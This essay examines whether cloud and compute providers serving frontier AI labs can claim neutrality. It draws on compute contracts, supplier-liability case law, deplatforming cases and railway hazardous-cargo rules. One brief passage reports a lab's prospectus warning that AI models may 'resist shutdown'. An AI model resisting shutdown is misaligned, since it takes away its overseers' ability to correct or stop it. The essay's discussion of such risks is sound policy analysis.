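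Press totals of Anthropic's compute commitments often add minimums to maximums. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating one such estimate, of up to $807 billion, as a fixed liability. Anthropic later put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

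The restrictions in the table bind Anthropic, so a provider that says its contract forces it to keep supplying Anthropic would have to cite another clause. In a September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might act so that its compute "is curtailed, repriced, or terminated", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. SpaceX's May filing, quoted in Willison (2026), gave the 90-day exit to both parties, so SpaceX can also end the deal. SpaceX has since more than doubled the original deal, and each time it expanded the deal, it chose again to supply Anthropic.

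The minimums do help the providers in one respect. Amazon gets paid even if Anthropic pauses a training run for a safety check, so it has little financial reason to rush the lab. SpaceX has more to lose from a pause, because a customer with a 90-day exit may leave if it isn't using the compute.

### A share in the customer

Compute providers also invest in the labs they supply. Microsoft owned 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, according to Infobae. Its investments in OpenAI added $207 million to its profit that quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and may invest $20 billion more, Mint reports, though its stake cannot exceed 12%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares in Anthropic when Anthropic goes public.

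Zinner (2026) observes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the companies Anthropic pays for compute are also among its shareholders and lenders. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, summarising a Fortune report, lists potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

The large cloud providers also sell the labs' models. Reuters calculates in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. A provider with that arrangement earns money both when the lab trains a model and when somebody uses it.

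All of these companies have a stake in the outcome. SpaceX has one even without shares, because it depends on Anthropic's rent. These stakes matter most to the claim that a provider stands apart from its customer's business, because the provider gains when that business does well.

The providers can answer that a stake in a company's success is not a stake in its wrongdoing. Amazon profits if Anthropic sells a safe and useful model, and could lose its whole investment if Anthropic causes a disaster. It has no voting shares, board seat or board observer, so it cannot direct what the lab does. This answer is fair but incomplete. An investor can lose no more than it put in, while its gains have no such limit, and people outside the company bear any harm beyond what the company can pay for. An investor can therefore profit from a gamble that is bad for everyone else, even if it wishes nobody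 harm.

### What the bill reveals

A provider can estimate the size of a lab's work from the billing records it already holds. They show how many chips the lab rented and for how long, and the chipmaker publishes how fast each chip runs. The number of operations the chips performed is roughly

> chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's top speed that the work achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a large training run might manage 40%. An Nvidia H100, a chip that labs have used widely since 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a lab rents 100,000 of them for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, the sum is

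> 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. The lab in this example could pass that threshold in 29 days. A student who rents one such chip for six hours uses less than a ten-millionth of that amount.

Utilisation is the least reliable number in the calculation, but it hardly matters here, because any figure above 13% takes the total over the threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The greater uncertainty is what the chips were doing, since a lab may divide the cluster among several experiments or use it to answer customers' questions. A training run that used a third of the chips would still just reach the threshold. If the lab spread the run over several providers' data centers, each provider would see only part of it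 and might wrongly conclude that the model fell below the threshold.

Public documents supply some of the missing information. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute and infrastructure budget on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Amazon has little need for this estimate because it built a campus, Rainier, dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models.

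A provider with a large lab contract knows its customer and usually knows the kind of work, but that doesn't mean it knows harm will follow. A company that sells explosives to a quarry knows the quarry's name and knows that it blasts rock, but doesn't know that a particular blast will bring down a neighbour's wall. Similarly, a compute provider can't tell from billing records whether a frontier model will help someone build a weapon, and often the lab itself doesn't know until it has trained and tested the model.

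### How courts treat a supplier who knows

American courts have long had to decide when a seller who knows that a customer is breaking the law becomes a party to the crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), merchants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York, and prosecutors charged them with conspiracy alongside the distillers. An appeals court threw out the merchants' convictions. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a seller must do more than know that buyers will break the law and must promote their venture, "make it his own, have a stake in its outcome".

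The Supreme Court agreed with the result but gave a narrower reason. Some of the merchants may well have known that their goods were going to illegal distillers, but no evidence showed that they knew the distillers were conspiring. The Court held that a supplier who does not know of a conspiracy does not join it merely by selling goods that help it.

Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld a supplier's conviction. The supplier, a drug company in Buffalo, had sold morphine by post to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town. Tate was ordering thousands of half-grain tablets a month when an average doctor needed about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that doctors with drug convictions were buying from it, but the company kept offering bulk discounts.

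The company relied on *Falcone*, but the Court distinguished the sugar in that case, an ordinary article of trade, from morphine, which the law restricted because it was so easy to misuse. The nature of the goods and the size of the orders helped show that the company knew what Tate was doing, and its discounts and long run of sales helped show that it meant to help him. The Court held that a jury could find a conspiracy on this evidence, which went beyond knowledge and indifference to "informed and interested cooperation". It added that the company's stake in the venture was relevant, though perhaps not essential.

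In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court applied both decisions to a business much closer to a compute provider. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He told the police that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The court said that knowledge alone could sometimes prove intent, for instance if the seller charged criminals inflated prices, sold goods with no lawful use, or did an abnormal amount of business with criminals. It found none of these in Lauria's case and threw out the conspiracy charge. But it suggested that the answer might differ for a serious crime, so that someone who knowingly supplied a service to kidnappers could not use indifference as a defense.

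Recent Supreme Court decisions have concerned aiding and abetting, which requires no agreement between helper and wrongdoer. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and had done too little to stop it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The anti-terrorism statute makes helpers liable only if they knowingly give substantial assistance, which the Court read to require conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated the group like any other user, at arm's length and with little interest in what it posted.

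In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against the industry, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by gun dealers. The Court accepted that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it, but held unanimously that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. That would require the manufacturers to take part in the crimes as in "something that [they wish] to bring about", which is more than knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to stop them.

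*Cox v. Sony* (2026) went furthest. An agent for the record companies had sent Cox more than 160,000 infringement notices in two years, each identifying a particular subscriber's connection. In that time Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies a billion dollars. The Supreme Court still held that Cox was not liable, because it had neither induced the infringement nor tailored its service to it. The Court accepted no other proof of intent.

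### Are labs more like distillers or doctors?

Compute resembles sugar more than morphine. Banks and birdsong researchers use the same chips as frontier labs, and no American law rations them among domestic customers. Bulk discounts are common in the cloud business, and an order for 100,000 chips is normal for a frontier lab, though it would be odd for a small business.

Other features of the large contracts fit *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* less well. In *Taamneh*, the Court observed that people do not usually blame internet and mobile phone companies for offering their services to "the public writ large". A data center built for Anthropic is not open to the public in that sense. The gun manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico failed to identify the dealers it complained about. Amazon, by contrast, sells directly to Anthropic. The Court in *Taamneh* also left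 open cases in which someone provides a routine service in an unusual way, or supplies goods so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group could amount to helping with an attack. It cited *Direct Sales* as a comparison.

These differences make a provider's help more substantial and its knowledge more definite, but a claim for aiding and abetting also requires that the customer did something wrongful. In each of these cases, someone other than the supplier had broken the law, or allegedly had. A lab does not break the law merely by training a large model. If it later does something wrongful, the injured person would still have to show that the provider knowingly took part.

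An injured person might do better to sue the provider for its own negligence. Under the usual rule, which the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* calls supplying a chattel to an incompetent user, a person is liable for handing over a thing when he knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. A man who lends his car to a drunk friend can be liable even if he never wanted a crash. A provider could object that a rented data center is not a chattel and that the lab is hardly incompetent, and a court would have to extend the rule to cover compute. Still, the recent decisions interpret statutes and the law on helping others with their wrongs, and they leave ordinary negligence law mostly unchanged.

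A provider could not protect itself by deliberately staying ignorant. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this *willful blindness* as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A provider that sells encryption because hospitals and banks want it is not willfully blind, but it might be if it suspected that a lab was doing something illegal and urged the lab to turn the encryption on.

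### What providers can say in reply

Knowing a customer's name is not evidence against the customer. Banks and insurers treat long acquaintance with a well-known company as a reason for confidence, and a provider could reasonably do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI are lawful businesses with published safety policies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A provider that reads a developer's framework and finds nothing alarming has some evidence in the developer's favour.

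Providers also have a good reason not to look too closely at their customers' work. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all build models that compete with their customers'. According to Reuters, Anthropic already worries that the clouds can see its prices and contract terms, which might influence how they allocate compute. If Google's engineers inspected Anthropic's training code for signs of danger, they would also see a rival's secrets. Use-blindness therefore protects the customer as well as being convenient for the provider.

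The courts also had reasons for their leniency. In *Taamneh*, the Court feared that a broad rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods, however distant their connection to the wrongdoer. If knowledge were enough for liability, the grocer in Utica would have to question anyone who bought a lot of sugar, and Cox would have to disconnect a household because a teenager downloaded songs. Nobody would gain much if fear of liability led suppliers to refuse every customer who had drawn a complaint.

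These are strong replies to the charge that a provider is an accomplice, but a weaker defense of not asking questions. The courts were worried about merchants with countless customers and a remote connection to any harm, and a provider with one tenant in a building has neither. Rivals could avoid inspecting each other by letting an independent evaluator examine the model and report only whether it found a serious danger.

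Providers already attach conditions to their support when they care about the result. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, and Mint reports that each depends on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. Amazon could instead make an instalment depend on a safety test and ask Anthropic for the results, just as it can ask how many chips Anthropic is running.

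### What the labs' warnings add

A provider that did ask might begin with the S-1, where Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times reports that the company mentions cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, and cites recent security incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI systems act on their own. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warns that models may "resist shutdown" and may develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

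How much weight to give these statements depends partly on why Anthropic made them. A company lists risks in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later claim they weren't warned, which gives its lawyers reason to include every risk they can. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that long lists are common. But few companies list human extinction among their risks, and the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

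The warnings change little under the legal test for aiding and abetting. The gun manufacturers were not liable even though they knew that some of their guns were going to criminals. Someone who warns that a disaster with a model could happen knows less than that, because they don't know that it will.

The warnings do more to weaken a moral excuse. The seller of explosives could not have foreseen Thursday's accident, but suppose the quarry had written to say that its fuses were unreliable and that it might not have time to test them. The seller still would not know that anyone would be hurt, but it would know enough to ask about the fuses before sending the next load. If it sent the load without asking, it could hardly call the accident a surprise. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX have all received a comparable warning from the same customer, and the first three have invested in that customer.

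Anthropic also told investors in the filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The neutrality defense assumes that the lab, which made the decisions, will answer for the damage. A provider that has read the filing knows that the lab might be unable to pay, and that the people it injured would then have good reason to seek compensation from the lab's compute providers.

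## Have cloud and internet companies acted as neutral carriers?

Cloud and internet companies serve most of their customers without asking what they are doing. But in a few famous cases, a company has cut off a customer because of what the customer was doing, usually after a public outcry.

| Customer and provider | Trigger | Notice | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon (December 2010) | Release of secret American diplomatic cables | None reported | The site moved to a Swedish host |
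| Daily Stormer, Cloudflare (August 2017) | The site's claim that Cloudflare secretly agreed with it | None reported | Attackers knocked the site offline, but it later returned |
| 8chan, Cloudflare (August 2019) | A mass shooting in El Paso, Texas | Hours | The forum vanished for about three months and came back as 8kun |
| Parler, Amazon (January 2021) | Posts encouraging violence, around the time of the attack on the US Capitol | About a day | The network was offline for about five weeks |
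| Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare (September 2022) | Threats against people the forum had targeted | None reported | The forum found other suppliers, lost some of them and survived |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft (September 2025) | Press reports of mass surveillance | None published, though Microsoft had announced a review six weeks earlier | The unit lost some services and had reportedly already moved its data |

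### Amazon and its terms of service

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Its site was under attack, so it rented servers from Amazon to stay online. Staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon to ask about the arrangement, and Amazon ended it within about a day.

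Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted the decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms, which required customers to control the rights to their content and not to injure anyone with it. The first reason was strange, because American law gives no copyright in documents that federal employees write as part of their jobs. The second depended on Amazon's opinion of how careful its customer had been, since Amazon did not believe that anybody could have edited so many documents well enough to protect the innocent people named in them. A provider would make a similar judgment if it decided that a lab had released a model without testing it enough.

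No court had ruled against WikiLeaks when Amazon stopped hosting it. If Amazon acted because of a threat from the senator's office, the case would resemble *Carlin*, in which a prosecutor's threat made the telephone company's disconnection unconstitutional. If Amazon acted on its own, as it said, it judged the customer itself. Either way, Amazon did not leave that judgment to the courts.

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, four days after the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and had concluded that Parler could not keep such posts off its site. Parler sued, arguing that its contract entitled it to thirty days' notice and that Amazon treated it more harshly than it treated Twitter, where users had been calling for the vice-president to be hanged.

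On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service during the case. She found that the contract let Amazon act immediately against a customer who broke its terms, and that Parler had not denied breaking them. She rejected the comparison with Twitter because Amazon did not host Twitter's feed and so could not have switched it off. She also disagreed that the public interest favored making Amazon host violent content.

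This was a preliminary ruling on one contract, but it shows how much freer a cloud company is than the telephone company in *Brophy*, which could not refuse its lines on suspicion that bookmakers would benefit. Amazon could act on its own suspicions, and the court would not make it wait. Parler also complained that it did not get the same terms as Twitter, but the judge did not have to decide how Amazon would have treated two similar customers.

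### Cloudflare's rule and its exceptions

Cloudflare has tried harder than most companies to be neutral, and has published a long explanation each time it has fallen short. On 16 August 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that had celebrated the death of an anti-fascist protester in Charlottesville, Virginia. Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope* reports that GoDaddy and Google had already refused to serve the site. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince, cited terms that let the company end any account at its sole discretion. He wrote that the "tipping point" was the site's claim that Cloudflare's staff secretly supported its ideology.

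Prince wrote more bluntly in an email to his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the site off the internet, and added, "No one should have that power". Soon after Cloudflare withdrew its protection, attackers knocked the site offline, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*. Prince had predicted a similar outcome, writing that attacks had grown so large that anyone who upset people and lacked a network like Cloudflare's would lose their site.

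The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the decision. It warned that companies would soon use the same tactics against people whose opinions it shared, and pointed to past attempts to suppress the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Fortune (2017) reports that the Foundation worried most about security services and sellers of domain names, because they often have few competitors. The Counter Extremism Project complained in *Don't Call Us Nazis, We Just Take Their Money* that Cloudflare had done too little. It objected that the Daily Stormer had not clearly broken any particular policy, while other extremist sites kept their service.

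In August 2019 a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso after apparently posting a manifesto on 8chan, a forum that the Christchurch mosque attacker had also used that March. Cloudflare announced the next day that it would drop the forum at midnight. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince expressed unease about the company's role as an arbiter of content and appealed to the rule of law. He conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He also admitted that the Daily Stormer was back online with another company's help and that the site claimed to have more readers than ever.

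Cloudflare disowned both decisions in its August 2022 policy, which sorts its services into three layers:

- **Hosting**, where Cloudflare itself stores the content. It may remove malware, material that exploits children and anything else it considers illegal or harmful, but tries to remove as little as possible.
- **Security services**, which stand between a site and its attackers while another company does the hosting. Cloudflare ends these for organisations under sanctions and for content that is illegal in the United States. It generally obeys foreign court orders too, but only within the country concerned.
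- **Core services**, such as the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address. Cloudflare usually fights orders to restrict these, because it can't easily limit the effect to one country, and the strictest country would end up setting the rule for everyone.

The telephone comparison applies to the security layer, and by extension to the core services. Two ideas support the division. The first is that the organisation closest to the content can best judge it and act most precisely. Cloudflare's *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* explains that the company can't remove content it does not host, so it forwards complaints to the host. The second is that withdrawing protection leaves the decision to whoever is willing to attack the site. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, accepts that the first idea may look logical technically but finds it troublesome in practice.

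Cloudflare broke its three-day-old policy on 3 September 2022, when Prince blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people. One of their targets, a transgender streamer named Clara Sorrenti, was leading a campaign for Cloudflare to drop the site. Prince said that threats had escalated over two days into an emergency that endangered lives, and that the police, whom Cloudflare had alerted, were responding too slowly. He denied that the campaign was the direct reason for the block and called his own decision dangerous.

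Cloudflare kept the policy afterwards. That December, in *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse*, it argued that any process for limiting access to the internet should be thoughtful and "well-grounded in human rights principles". On its *Our approach to abuse* page, it still treats services that pass traffic through differently from those that host content.

### Which layer does a training cluster belong to?

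Renting out a training cluster is a form of hosting. Unlike a security company, the compute provider can't forward a complaint to the host, because no other company stands between it and the lab's work. The European Union's Digital Services Act also classes cloud computing as hosting.

Cloudflare's argument about attackers does not apply to compute providers either. When Cloudflare withdraws protection from a site, attackers can decide whether anyone gets to read it. When a compute provider ends a lab's rental, the training run stops, but the lab is not exposed to attack. The customers also differ. A lab that rents 100,000 GPUs pays for them, whereas Prince and Starzak explain that Cloudflare decided early on to make its security tools as widely available as it could, and that most of its customers pay nothing.

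Cloudflare still sees room for restraint when it hosts content. Prince and Starzak give the example of an online shopping platform that has millions of customers and uses Cloudflare's storage. If one customer breaks the rules, Cloudflare will not automatically cut off the whole platform. A lab that offers a chatbot to millions of people is in a similar position, and a compute provider could reasonably leave the lab to deal with a user who asks the chatbot to write malware. The comparison no longer holds when the lab itself is careless, because the lab is then causing the problem and the provider is the next closest company to it.

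The telephone comparison still partly holds because a compute provider may be unable to intervene precisely. A host can delete one file and leave the rest of a site alone, but a compute provider that can't see inside a lab's work may only be able to switch off machines. If those machines also run a model for paying users, this would cut off those users too. That risk is a reason to intervene carefully, but it doesn't justify never intervening. Under Cloudflare's principle of acting narrowly, the provider should first ask the lab to stop the particular run.

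Refusing service also harms some customers more than others. Prince and Starzak note that content Cloudflare removes stays offline only until somebody publishes it elsewhere. Parler needed about five weeks to find a new host, and a lab that lost its main cluster would probably need much longer, because few companies have that many chips to spare. Refusal is therefore more damaging to the lab, but also more likely to stop whatever worried the provider.

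### Refusing a government, and promising not to

Microsoft's 2025 decision is the closest of the six to a provider policing how customers use its compute. That August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September Brad Smith announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades.

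Microsoft relied on business records that showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. A compute provider holds similar records about a lab.

The slower process gave the unit time to prepare. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, apparently intending to use Amazon instead. If so, Microsoft ended its own role in the surveillance but didn't stop it. Microsoft still had a reason to withdraw, since a firm can decline to take part in something it can't prevent. But a customer with six weeks to prepare and another supplier available may lose very little when a firm withdraws.

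Google and Amazon reportedly gave up much of their power to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that the contract bars them from suspending Israel's access or restricting how it uses their services, even if it breaks their usual terms. Israeli officials had reportedly feared that employees, shareholders or activists might press the companies to pull out. According to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft also bid for the contract and lost partly because it would not accept some of Israel's demands.

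Google has said that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reported clauses, unless the terms bind Israel but Google has given up its main way of enforcing them.

The reported clauses provide use-blindness to only one customer. A telephone company ignores the content of everyone's calls, whereas Google and Amazon can still cut off almost any other customer who breaks their rules. Because this arrangement violates equal terms, a supplier that agreed to it could not cite it as evidence of general neutrality. It also shows that a customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate an exemption. A frontier lab that spends over $100 billion with one provider might ask for something similar, and the provider would choose whether to agree.

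### Has anyone cut off a frontier lab?

No compute provider is widely known to have refused a frontier lab, or withdrawn compute from one, on safety grounds. Some may have turned labs away during private negotiations, since they would have had little reason to announce it. American export controls have kept some Chinese labs from getting the best chips, but a supplier that obeys those controls is following the government's judgment instead of its own.

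The closest thing to a refusal is Musk's warning in May 2026 that SpaceX could take its compute back from Anthropic. In a reply on X, he said this could happen if AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the contract contained such a condition. NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reported that the contract "allegedly" includes a "Humanity Clause", but gave no source.

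No published contract text confirms the condition. The passage Willison quotes from SpaceX's May prospectus gives the notice period but does not mention harm. That month, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. SpaceX argued in June against filing it, citing the short notice period, the same firm reports in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

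Under the later terms Anthropic disclosed in October, neither side can give notice of termination before January 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If the contract has no clause about harm and no general power to suspend service, Musk could not lawfully take back the compute until spring 2027, however much harm Anthropic's AI caused.

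Musk has also given a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, for taking the compute back. On 28 May he wrote that SpaceX might need it "if compute gets super tight". To support his July promise not to hurt Anthropic badly, he pointed out that Tesla had opened its patents and charging network to other carmakers, the Star-Telegram reports. That is a claim about equal terms, which Musk could offer while still judging what Anthropic does with the chips.

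In November, an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts suggested that Anthropic's contract would not run past the middle of 2027. Infobae reports that Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but hoped not to. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice.

Musk's May condition specifies a type of conduct, which is better than a bare right to cancel. But it doesn't define harm to humanity, and it leaves SpaceX alone to decide whether harm has happened. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil" three months before he accepted it as a customer. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than who was in charge, because Musk "can change his mind". Cloudflare's users had the same problem in 2017, when one man in a bad mood could decide whether a site stayed online.

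Amazon reportedly took a different course in June 2026, when it warned the US government about Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A supplier that takes its concerns to the government leaves the decision to a public body, so it can still say that it lacks the standing to judge its customer, but not that it takes no interest in what the customer makes. The warning evidently did not end the relationship, since Anthropic is still committed to spending heavily with Amazon, according to its October filing. Amazon's motives are hard to determine because it is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor.

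### Do a few refusals forfeit the defense?

Famous refusals of service are a poor guide to how often companies refuse it. Prince and Starzak wrote that Cloudflare receives demands to end security services over offensive content thousands of times a day. Even at only a thousand a day, Cloudflare would have received about 1.8 million demands in the five years between the Daily Stormer and Kiwi Farms, and it became known for complying three times. Many of those demands must have concerned the same sites, and the count of three leaves out content that Cloudflare removed because it was illegal. Still, Cloudflare refuses service so rarely that its general practice is to serve people it dislikes.

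The older kinds of neutrality also allowed exceptions. An innkeeper could turn away a felon, and Judge Wilkey did not think that a ban on gambling and obscenity stopped a cable company from being a carrier. Whether a supplier refuses under a rule it would apply to anybody matters more than whether it makes exceptions.

Suppose a village hall rents its rooms to any club that pays. If the caretaker evicts the chess club because its members were throwing chairs, he can still say that the hall takes no side between chess and bridge. He would struggle to explain why the bridge club should feel secure if he instead evicted the chess club because its members had been telling people that he secretly prefers chess.

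The Daily Stormer decision resembles the second eviction, as Prince more or less admitted. The Kiwi Farms decision is closer to the first. Cloudflare said that lives were in immediate danger and the police could not act in time, a reason that could apply to any customer. A company without general authority to judge its customers can still be right to step in during an emergency, just as a passer-by may stop a stabbing without being a police officer. Microsoft's decision also followed a general rule, although a rule against mass surveillance requires more judgment than one against imminent violence.

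A harder objection is that each time a company drops a site, keeping the others looks more like a choice. Until 2017 Cloudflare could say that it never dropped a site for its opinions. Once it had dropped one, the Counter Extremism Project could ask why it kept others, and authoritarian governments could ask why it would not drop sites for them too. Cloudflare then had to explain where it drew the line, even though keeping a site did not necessarily mean approving of it.

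The same is true of a provider that serves frontier labs, and it affects each ground of the defense differently. A past refusal does little damage to the argument from public benefit, because a general rule of openness with narrow exceptions may well have better results than a rule with none. It damages the argument from standing more. Amazon judged how carefully WikiLeaks had edited its documents, so it can't easily maintain that a cloud company has no business judging how carefully a customer works. As for ignorance, the companies in these cases had not known everything their customers were doing, and much of their information came from outsiders, but they treated what they learned as their concern and acted on it.

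Cloudflare's defenders also have an argument that compute providers lack, because Cloudflare has millions of customers. Anyone can compare its three exceptions with all the sites it protected despite complaints and see what its practice is. SpaceX and Amazon each supply only a few frontier labs. Neither has publicly refused one on safety grounds, which may mean that they are neutral, that they trust these labs, or that they want the money. They have too few customers to have established a practice that would show which.

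## Do neutrality norms hold for goods that can cause catastrophes?

Serving everyone benefits the public only if the worst customers do less harm than gatekeepers would. A forum of harassers can ruin lives, but some goods can poison a whole town. American law deals with the suppliers of such goods in three ways. Railways must carry chlorine for any shipper who follows the safety rules, drug distributors must hold back suspicious orders, and owners of plutonium may deliver it only to someone with a licence. Railways are the best example for defenders of neutrality, because their duty to serve applies even when the cargo could kill many people.

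### Railways that may not refuse

Chlorine is used to purify drinking water and make plastics, but it is also a poison gas. Regulators class it as a *toxic inhalation hazard*, a substance that can kill people who breathe it. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railway service and rates, held a hearing on such cargo in July 2008. According to the transcript, *Common Carrier Obligation of Railroads* (2008), American railways moved about 100,000 carloads of these substances in 2007, or 0.3% of their traffic.

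A railway has to meet only reasonable requests for service. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) describes that standard as flexible, but a railway still needs a good reason to refuse, and danger alone is not one.

In the 1970s, 22 eastern railways tried to avoid their duty to carry spent nuclear fuel and reactor waste. They left these materials out of their published rates and carried them only under private contracts. A typical contract let the railway stop service at will, limited its liability, and required a special train of fewer than five cars moving at low speed. Electricity companies and a federal energy agency complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Board's predecessor, which ordered the railways to publish rates for these materials.

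The railways challenged the order and lost in *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (Peck, 1979). They had argued that the cargo was uniquely dangerous, and called their own safety records "lamentably poor" to show that they were unfit to carry it regularly. Peck held that a railway may not refuse a shipment that meets the federal safety rules. Peck said a railway that thinks those rules are too weak should complain to the agencies that wrote them. None of the 22 railways had commented on the rules when it had the chance. A railway could still ask the Commission to approve stricter conditions, including special trains, if they were reasonable. A carrier can therefore be neutral between customers and still insist on handling a dangerous cargo carefully.

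Union Pacific tested the duty again in 2009. According to the Surface Transportation Board (2009), it had declined to quote rates for new chlorine shipments that would travel an average of 1,900 miles and pass through two cities that the government considered likely terrorist targets. The railway petitioned the Board for permission to refuse the shipments, arguing that customers could buy chlorine from closer suppliers. Watson reports in *Shippers Oppose Petition By Union Pacific Seeking STB Permission to Decline Hazmat* that only one other railway supported the petition, while the Transportation Department and the Transportation Security Administration opposed it.

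The Board ruled against Union Pacific that June. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) notes that the railway had recently carried chlorine for the same shipper to two of the destinations it was now refusing to serve. The security agency had also told the Board that the risks were "appropriately mitigated", and the Board would not replace that judgment with its own or the railway's.

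Even a tiny new railway can't exclude toxic gases from its service. James Riffin and a partner applied to run about 800 feet of track in New Jersey and asked to exclude these gases, partly because the insurance would cost too much. The Surface Transportation Board rejected the application, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. In *James Riffin v. Surface Transportation Board*, Rogers (2013) reasoned that comprehensive safety rules make a request to carry dangerous cargo presumptively reasonable, and that the national network would develop gaps if each new railway could choose its cargo. The expense didn't justify the exclusion, because a carrier has to perform its duties even when they cause it hardship. Rogers deferred to the Board's reading of the statute, which courts no longer have to do, but *Akron* had reached a similar result without that deference.

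In all three cases a public agency had already decided that the cargo could travel safely. A Transportation Department official told the 2008 hearing that this system began in May 1908, when Congress ordered safety rules for explosives after a series of dynamite explosions on trains. Deaths fell from 52 in 1907 to 26 in 1908 and 6 in 1909, and there were none from 1913 to 1915, although shipments increased. The rules can't explain the whole decline, since deaths had halved in the year Congress acted. Still, a railway that carries dynamite under such rules can point to a competent authority that has judged the danger, while a compute provider can't because no agency has approved the lab's training run.

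### Who pays when the gas escapes?

Early on 6 January 2005, a switch in the wrong position sent a Norfolk Southern freight train onto a side track in Graniteville, South Carolina, at about 47 miles an hour, and it hit a parked train. NTSB's *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192* (2005), the federal accident report, records that the crash derailed three tank cars of chlorine and broke one open. The gas killed nine people, and at least 529 sought treatment, according to CDC's *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*.

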